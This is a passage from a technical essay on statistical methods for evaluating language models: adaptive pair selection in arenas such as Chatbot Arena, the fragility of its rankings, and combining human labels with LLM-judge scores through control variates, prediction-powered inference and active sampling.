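RUCB's own bounds can also be always valid, but only with a larger bonus. Zoghi and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, all the bounds hold at every step after a certain point. For three systems and 95% probability, this guarantee starts at step 8 if $\alpha = 2$, but only after more than $10^{198}$ steps if $\alpha = 0.51$, the value Mohankumar and Khapra used. The bounds can therefore be useless for deciding when to stop, even with a setting that finds the winner quickly.

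No rule can quickly separate two systems that are almost equal, so an evaluator should set a budget in advance and treat the leading systems as tied if the comparisons haven't separated them by the time it runs out.

### Reliability figures that are too high

Teachers and examiners use a related method, adaptive comparative judgement, to rank pupils' work. They compare two essays at a time, and a program pairs essays that seem close in quality. Simulations have shown that this pairing can inflate the usual estimate of reliability (the share of the spread in scores that is not due to measurement error), even when the judgements are random.

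The inflation occurs because chance results influence which pairs people compare next. Suppose ten systems are equally good, but early luck has put them in an order, and each has won 60% of its comparisons with the next one down. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds of 1.5 to 1 over nine steps and predicts that the first system would beat the last 97% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Comparing the first and last systems directly would soon expose the error, but an adaptive method avoids that pair because the predicted result is so lopsided. The scores are then spread too widely, which raises the reliability figure even though the systems don't differ in quality.

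An evaluator can avoid this by holding out some comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and checking how well the ranking predicts them.

### How public chat arenas choose pairs

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a rule that favours pairs for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most:

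$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{V}{n+1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of votes on the pair and $V$ is their estimated variance. At equal variance, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 400.

To stop this choice from affecting the ranking, they weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability of selection. If one pair is half as likely to be selected as another, each vote on it counts twice as much. The scores then approximate those from a study that compared all pairs equally often.

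Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes a simpler system in which public models usually have equal chances of selection, but new and leading ones may appear more often. Arena lists a model once its rating "stabilizes", after at least 1,000 votes and typically more. The policy doesn't define "stabilizes", so this is not a stopping rule with a known error rate.

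*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticized LMArena for sampling models unequally. The Decoder reported that the highest sampling rates for Google's and OpenAI's models were above 34%. The site had also deactivated 205 of 243 models but officially marked only 47 as deprecated. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

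Showing a model more often makes its score more precise but does not by itself raise it, and the weights should correct for other effects of uneven sampling. Developers may still benefit, because frequent sampling produces more conversations, and Arena shares some of these with them. The weights can't correct for retiring models, because the method requires every pair to have some chance of selection, and a retired model can never be compared with one released later. The ranking then depends entirely on the Bradley–Terry model to connect the two through other opponents.

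The two sides also disagree about private testing, in which a developer tries several unreleased versions and publishes the best. This favours versions that scored well by luck, as stopping at a favourable moment does. LMArena puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says it disappears as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average.

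### Rankings that depend on a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. There are too many combinations to try, so their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking.

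| Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved the version of GPT-4 in second place ahead of another version. It had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry model predicted the opposite result.

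This is less alarming than it sounds because the two versions were almost tied, and a few carefully chosen votes will always reverse two systems that close. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials for Chatbot Arena and in every trial for the other arenas. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. But it also has only six models, and a larger gap between its top models might explain its robustness equally well.

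Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, in which models with overlapping intervals can share first place. Changing which models held first place under that system took 29 votes instead of two. This is still only 0.05% of the total, so an evaluator should not treat the boundary of a tied group as exact either. When two systems are this close, choosing between them by price, speed or rate of serious errors makes more sense than paying for more votes.

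## Combining human labels with automatic scores

To combine human labels with automatic scores, an evaluator can have a metric or model judge score thousands of texts, ask people to judge a random few hundred of them, and use their judgements to correct the average automatic score. The corrected average is unbiased even if the metric is poor, but it is much more precise than an average of the human judgements alone only if the metric is good. By contrast, when a metric picks which texts people judge, as in the section on choosing texts, the average over those texts is biased.

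### The control-variate estimator

Suppose a system has summarized 10,000 articles and a metric has scored every summary. People rate a random 300 of the summaries from 0 to 100, and their ratings average 62. The metric averages 70 on those 300 summaries but only 67 on all 10,000. The sample therefore probably contains slightly better summaries than usual, and 62 is probably too high. The evaluator can correct for this:

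$$\hat\mu = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar y - \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the metric's average, $\bar y$ is the average human rating, and $\lambda$ is how many points human ratings typically rise for each point on the metric. The first term is the automatic average, and the bracketed term corrects it using the labelled summaries. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the estimate is $53.6 + (62 - 56) = 59.6$.

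Statisticians call a helper variable like the metric a control variate. In a random sample the two metric averages are equal in expectation, so they cancel and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. If there are many unlabelled texts, $\bar g_{\text{all}}$ hardly varies, and nearly all the variance comes from the $n$ labelled ones:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_g + \lambda^2\sigma_g^2}{n}$$

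The human and automatic scores have standard deviations $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_g$ and correlation $\rho$. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_y/\sigma_g$, the slope of a regression line through the labelled texts. It is then $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_y^2/n$, compared with $\sigma_y^2/n$ for human ratings alone.

The same formula works for win rates if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. For two systems that each win about half the time, the correlation is twice the judge's rate of agreement with people's votes, minus one.

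| Judge agrees with a human vote | Correlation | Human labels saved | 300 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 9% | 330 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% | 400 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% | 588 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% | 1,579 |

These savings depend on having a large pool of unlabelled texts. If the system has summarized only 1,000 articles, 300 labels combined with automatic scores at a correlation of 0.5 give an estimate about as precise as 364 labels alone would.

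To compare two systems by their ratings, the evaluator should apply the formula to the difference between their scores on each article. A metric may correlate well with human ratings only because both are low on hard articles. Taking the difference cancels this effect, so the correlation between metric differences and rating differences may be much lower.

### A small saving in 2018

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, introduced this method to the evaluation of generated text. They collected about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions, and combined them with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. This reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7–13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric can guarantee a lower variance.

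One cause was the metrics. The method depends on how well a metric correlates with human judgements of a single system's outputs, and a metric can rank systems well even if this correlation is weak. ROUGE-L ranked the question-answering systems much as people did, but for one system its correlation with human judgements of individual answers was only 0.31.

The other cause was disagreement between annotators. Let $\sigma_f^2$ be the variance of the texts' true average ratings, let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance between annotators rating the same text, and let $\gamma = \sigma_a^2/\sigma_f^2$. If $\rho_f$ is the metric's correlation with the true averages, the labels become more valuable by this factor:

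$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho_f^2+\gamma}$$

For overall ratings of summaries, $\gamma$ was 1.0, so even a perfect metric could only double the value of each label, because the annotators' noise remains. More generally, with one judgement per text, the largest share of labels that a metric or judge can save equals the correlation between two annotators' judgements. If two people choose the same summary 66% of the time, that correlation is about 0.32, so at most about 32% of the labels can be saved.

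Chaganty and colleagues recommend asking better questions. When annotators edited a summary until it was good, and the amount of editing served as its score, $\gamma$ fell to 0.36. But editing a summary cost about \$0.40, compared with \$0.15 for rating one. By their figures, editing needs about a third fewer summaries for the same relative precision, so it would cost about 80% more in total.

### Prediction-powered inference

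Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, applies the same idea to many other quantities, including medians and regression coefficients. The evaluator first calculates the quantity from the judge's scores on all texts, then uses the labelled texts to estimate how much it would change if human labels replaced those scores. For an average, the basic version adds the mean of human label minus judge score on the labelled texts to the judge's average over all texts, which is the control-variate formula with $\lambda = 1$.

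Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 can make the estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. If human and automatic scores have the same spread, the variance changes by a factor of $2(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.3 makes it 40% larger. PPI++ estimates the best $\lambda$ from the data, which restores the factor $1-\rho^2$, so it is normally the better choice.

An older approach, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects for the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge picks system A in 58% of comparisons. On labelled pairs, it picks A in 80% of cases where people prefer A and in 30% of cases where they prefer B. A's estimated win rate is then $(0.58 - 0.30)/(0.80 - 0.30) = 56\%$. Dividing by 0.50 doubles any error in the numerator, and the error grows further as the judge gets closer to guessing, because the divisor approaches zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy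 LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this estimator is never more precise than basic prediction-powered inference, and that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels.

High agreement with people does not remove the need for the correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which the systems were equally good and the judge was biased. On rating scales, significance tests on the judge's raw scores produced the most false differences when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, in the "almost perfect" range. This is probably because such a judge has little random noise, so even a small constant bias towards one system becomes statistically significant.

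### Do newer judges save more?

Model judges follow human opinion better than ROUGE does, but in published results they still reduce the number of human labels needed only moderately. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, report that in earlier studies the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. They also prove that if the judge's accuracy is no higher than the evaluated model's own score, the correction can at most halve the number of labels. This limit matters most for questions with right answers. When two close systems are compared by preference, each scores about 50% and a useful judge agrees with people more often than that, so the proof does not apply. Even so, with GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two for all six models.

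Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges on Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The error rates they report imply correlations of about 0.14 to 0.47 with people's votes, enough to save 2% to 22% of the labels. These correlations are rough, since each comes from fewer than 50 labelled votes. GPT-4o-mini did better on the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5.2, the newer model, did better on the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

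The corrected 90% intervals in that test were 27–30 points wide. An ordinary interval from the same 41–49 human votes would be about 24–26 points wide, so the judges apparently added no precision. The correction did make the judges' results more reliable. Without it, the intervals for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair never contained the true win rate.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge becomes worthwhile when the squared correlation reaches about 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63), at which point human labels are about 1.5 times as valuable. He recommends dropping the judge if the squared correlation is below 0.2. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only under some conditions.

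Current judges therefore improve on the 7–13% found in 2018 when people largely agree on what is good, as they might about factual errors, but probably not by much for overall preference between two good summaries. Models released since these tests may predict votes better, but disagreement between people will still limit how much they help. An evaluator can check how well a judge predicts human labels by labelling 50 to 100 random texts and calculating the correlation, though with so few labels the estimate will be uncertain by 0.1 or more.

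### Labelling uncertain texts more often

So far every text has had the same chance of getting a human label. If a judge is reliable on some texts and unreliable on others, labels on the unreliable ones are more useful. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each text $i$ its own probability $\pi_i$ of selection, and divide each correction by that probability:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - g_i)\right)$$

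Here $N$ is the number of texts, $g_i$ is the judge's score, $y_i$ is the human score, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person labels the text and 0 otherwise. A text with a 20% chance of selection represents five similar texts, so its correction counts five times. This inverse-probability weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, which labelling only the texts at the top of a list does not. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the technique to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

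Take four summaries and enough money for two labels on average. The judge is confident about the first two and unsure about the others.

| Summary | Judge's score | Human score | Chance of a label | Correction if a person labels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 0.2 | −2 / 0.2 = −10 |
| 2 | 70 | 72 | 0.2 | +2 / 0.2 = +10 |
| 3 | 75 | 55 | 0.8 | −20 / 0.8 = −25 |
| 4 | 55 | 65 | 0.8 | +10 / 0.8 = +12.5 |

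The judge's average is 70 and the true human average is 67.5. If people label summaries 3 and 4, the estimate is $70 + (-25 + 12.5)/4 = 66.9$. The estimate varies with the selection, but over many repetitions it averages exactly 67.5, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If every summary had a 50% chance of being labelled, the standard deviation would be 5.6 points.

The best probabilities for selecting texts to label are proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on each kind of text. Nobody knows these errors in advance, so Zrnic and Candès predict them from earlier labels or from the judge's stated confidence. In their experiments with opinion surveys, census data and proteins, active inference could save over 80% of the labels that random sampling without a model needed. The gain for preferences between summaries is likely to be much smaller. If people's chance of preferring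 system A is between 30% and 70% on every article, even a judge that predicts these chances exactly has a similar typical error on each article, and the best selection probabilities differ by less than 10%.

### Why very small probabilities are dangerous

Suppose the judge is wrongly confident about summary 3 and gives it only a 2% chance of a label. In 98% of studies, the summary is not labelled and its 20-point error goes uncorrected. In the other 2%, the correction is $-20/0.02 = -1{,}000$, which lowers the four-summary average by 250 points on a 100-point scale. The estimate is still unbiased, but this one summary adds a standard deviation of 35 points. If no such summary is selected, the confidence interval will also be misleadingly narrow, because the labelled data contain no sign of the error.

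Mixing in some uniform sampling remedies this. If the evaluator averages the 2% chance with the 50% chance under uniform sampling, summary 3 has a 26% chance of a label, and its contribution to the standard deviation falls from 35 points to 8.4. Zrnic and Candès use this half-and-half mixture by default when they choose labels one at a time.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) instead proposes using early labels to estimate how reliable the uncertainty scores are, and staying closer to uniform sampling when they are poor. The method was tested on three text-labelling tasks, including spotting misinformation in headlines, with uncertainty scores based on GPT-4o's stated confidence. GPT-4o was often overconfident, and sampling by its confidence alone often produced wide intervals. The robust method was essentially never worse than either uniform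 sampling or sampling by confidence alone.

### Buying labels only for undecided pairs

Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, combine an adaptive choice of pairs, as in the previous section, with a correction for metric errors:

1. A metric compares every pair of systems on all available inputs.
2. People judge a small batch of comparisons for each undecided pair.
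3. For each pair, a Bayesian model estimates how often the metric reports a win, tie or loss when people report each of these. It then combines the human and corrected metric results into a range of plausible win rates.
4. If one system is better with a probability above 97.5%, the pair counts as decided and gets no more labels.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all pairs are decided or the money runs out.

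Unlike the metric-assisted dueling bandits, the protocol aims to produce a ranking, and it never uses the metric's output in place of a human judgement.

The protocol used an average of 40% of the original human judgements across chatbots, summaries and translations. It used 43% without any metric and 38% with a simulated ideal metric, so almost all of the saving came from stopping early on easy pairs, which doesn't require automatic scores.

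The protocol's verdicts should also be treated with some caution. For the relevance of summaries, 90–93% of them matched the full human evaluation, but for translations only 65% did. In nearly all the mismatches, the protocol found a significant difference where the full evaluation had not. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the extra metric ratings revealed real differences. That can't explain the translation result, because the version without a metric also matched only 65% of the time. A more likely cause is that step 4 doesn't correct for repeated checking. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines model judgements and selective human labels with always-valid intervals like the one in the previous section. Using such intervals in step 4 would make the protocol safer.

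### A judge whose errors differ by system

A correction estimated from one system may be wrong for another. Suppose a judge overrates system A by 6 points and underrates system B by 2, and its average scores are 76 for A and 70 for B. The true averages are then 70 and 72. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of labels from both systems, the average error is 2 points, and the corrected scores of 74 and 68 still put A first, whereas correcting each system separately puts B first.

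Such differences are common. Deriu and colleagues found that metric errors differed for every pair of systems, and Chaganty and colleagues found that word-overlap metrics correlated better with human judgements for systems that copy more from the source. Dorner and colleagues show why strong systems are especially at risk of being underrated. If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, a better system loses points wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. If every system is right whenever the judge is, this reverses the ranking completely. They calculate that a judge with 85% agreement is guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart.

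Each system therefore needs its own labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per system, using the same randomly chosen articles for all of them. Ten systems would need 300 ratings, whereas correcting each of the 45 pairs separately with 30 preferences would take 1,350. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) reduces the labelling needed by pooling information about the judge's bias across related tasks, but how best to divide the labels between many tasks is still an open question.

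### Corrections from other texts or an older judge

Labels from one domain can give the wrong correction in another. If an automatic judge overrates news summaries by 3 points but summaries of court rulings by 10, a correction estimated from news leaves a bias of 7 points on the rulings. Adding more unlabelled rulings would only make the wrong result look more precise. Chen and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A weaker correlation with human judgements in the new domain is less serious, because if people label a fresh random sample there, the automatic scores only save fewer labels. Chaganty and colleagues cite a study in which a dialogue metric's correlation with human judgements fell from just under 0.35 to below 0.16 in another domain.

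Correcting an LLM judge for a presumed bias can also make it less accurate if the bias hasn't been checked against human labels. LLM judges often favour long answers, but on SummEval people also gave longer summaries higher scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting for length there reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 0.52 to 0.43, in a test on only 20 articles.

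The judge can change too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that successive versions of a judge are not interchangeable, and that stronger judges still favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. Evaluators should record the judge's exact version, rescore the labelled texts in every new study, and collect some fresh labels if the scores have changed.

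Labels used to tune the judge's prompt can't also be used to correct the judge's scores, because it will match the human labels unusually closely on those texts and the correction will be too small. Arawjo advises setting aside separate texts for tuning before looking at any of the data.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods move the judge's result towards the one the annotators would have given if they had labelled every text. This is the right correction for measuring readers' preferences, and random disagreement between annotators only widens the interval. But annotators can be wrong when the target is a fact, such as whether a summary contains a false statement.

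Suppose 90% of a system's summaries are accurate. An automatic judge classifies 90% of both accurate and inaccurate summaries correctly, and hurried annotators classify 80% of each correctly. The judge would then rate 82% of the summaries as accurate, and the annotators would rate 74% as accurate. Using the annotators' labels to correct the judge's estimate moves it from 82% to 74%, further from the truth, and a narrow confidence interval makes the wrong estimate look reliable.

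The judge's measured error rates become misleading as well. If the judge and the annotators make independent mistakes, a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with the annotators on only 74% of the summaries, so it appears less accurate than it is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the true rates if the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. That independence may well fail, because a fluent but false sentence can mislead both people and models.

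For factual accuracy, it seems better to pay for a few hundred careful checks against the article than for several times as many quick ones. An evaluator can measure the annotators' error rates by planting known errors in some of the texts or by having an expert recheck a random share of the labels.
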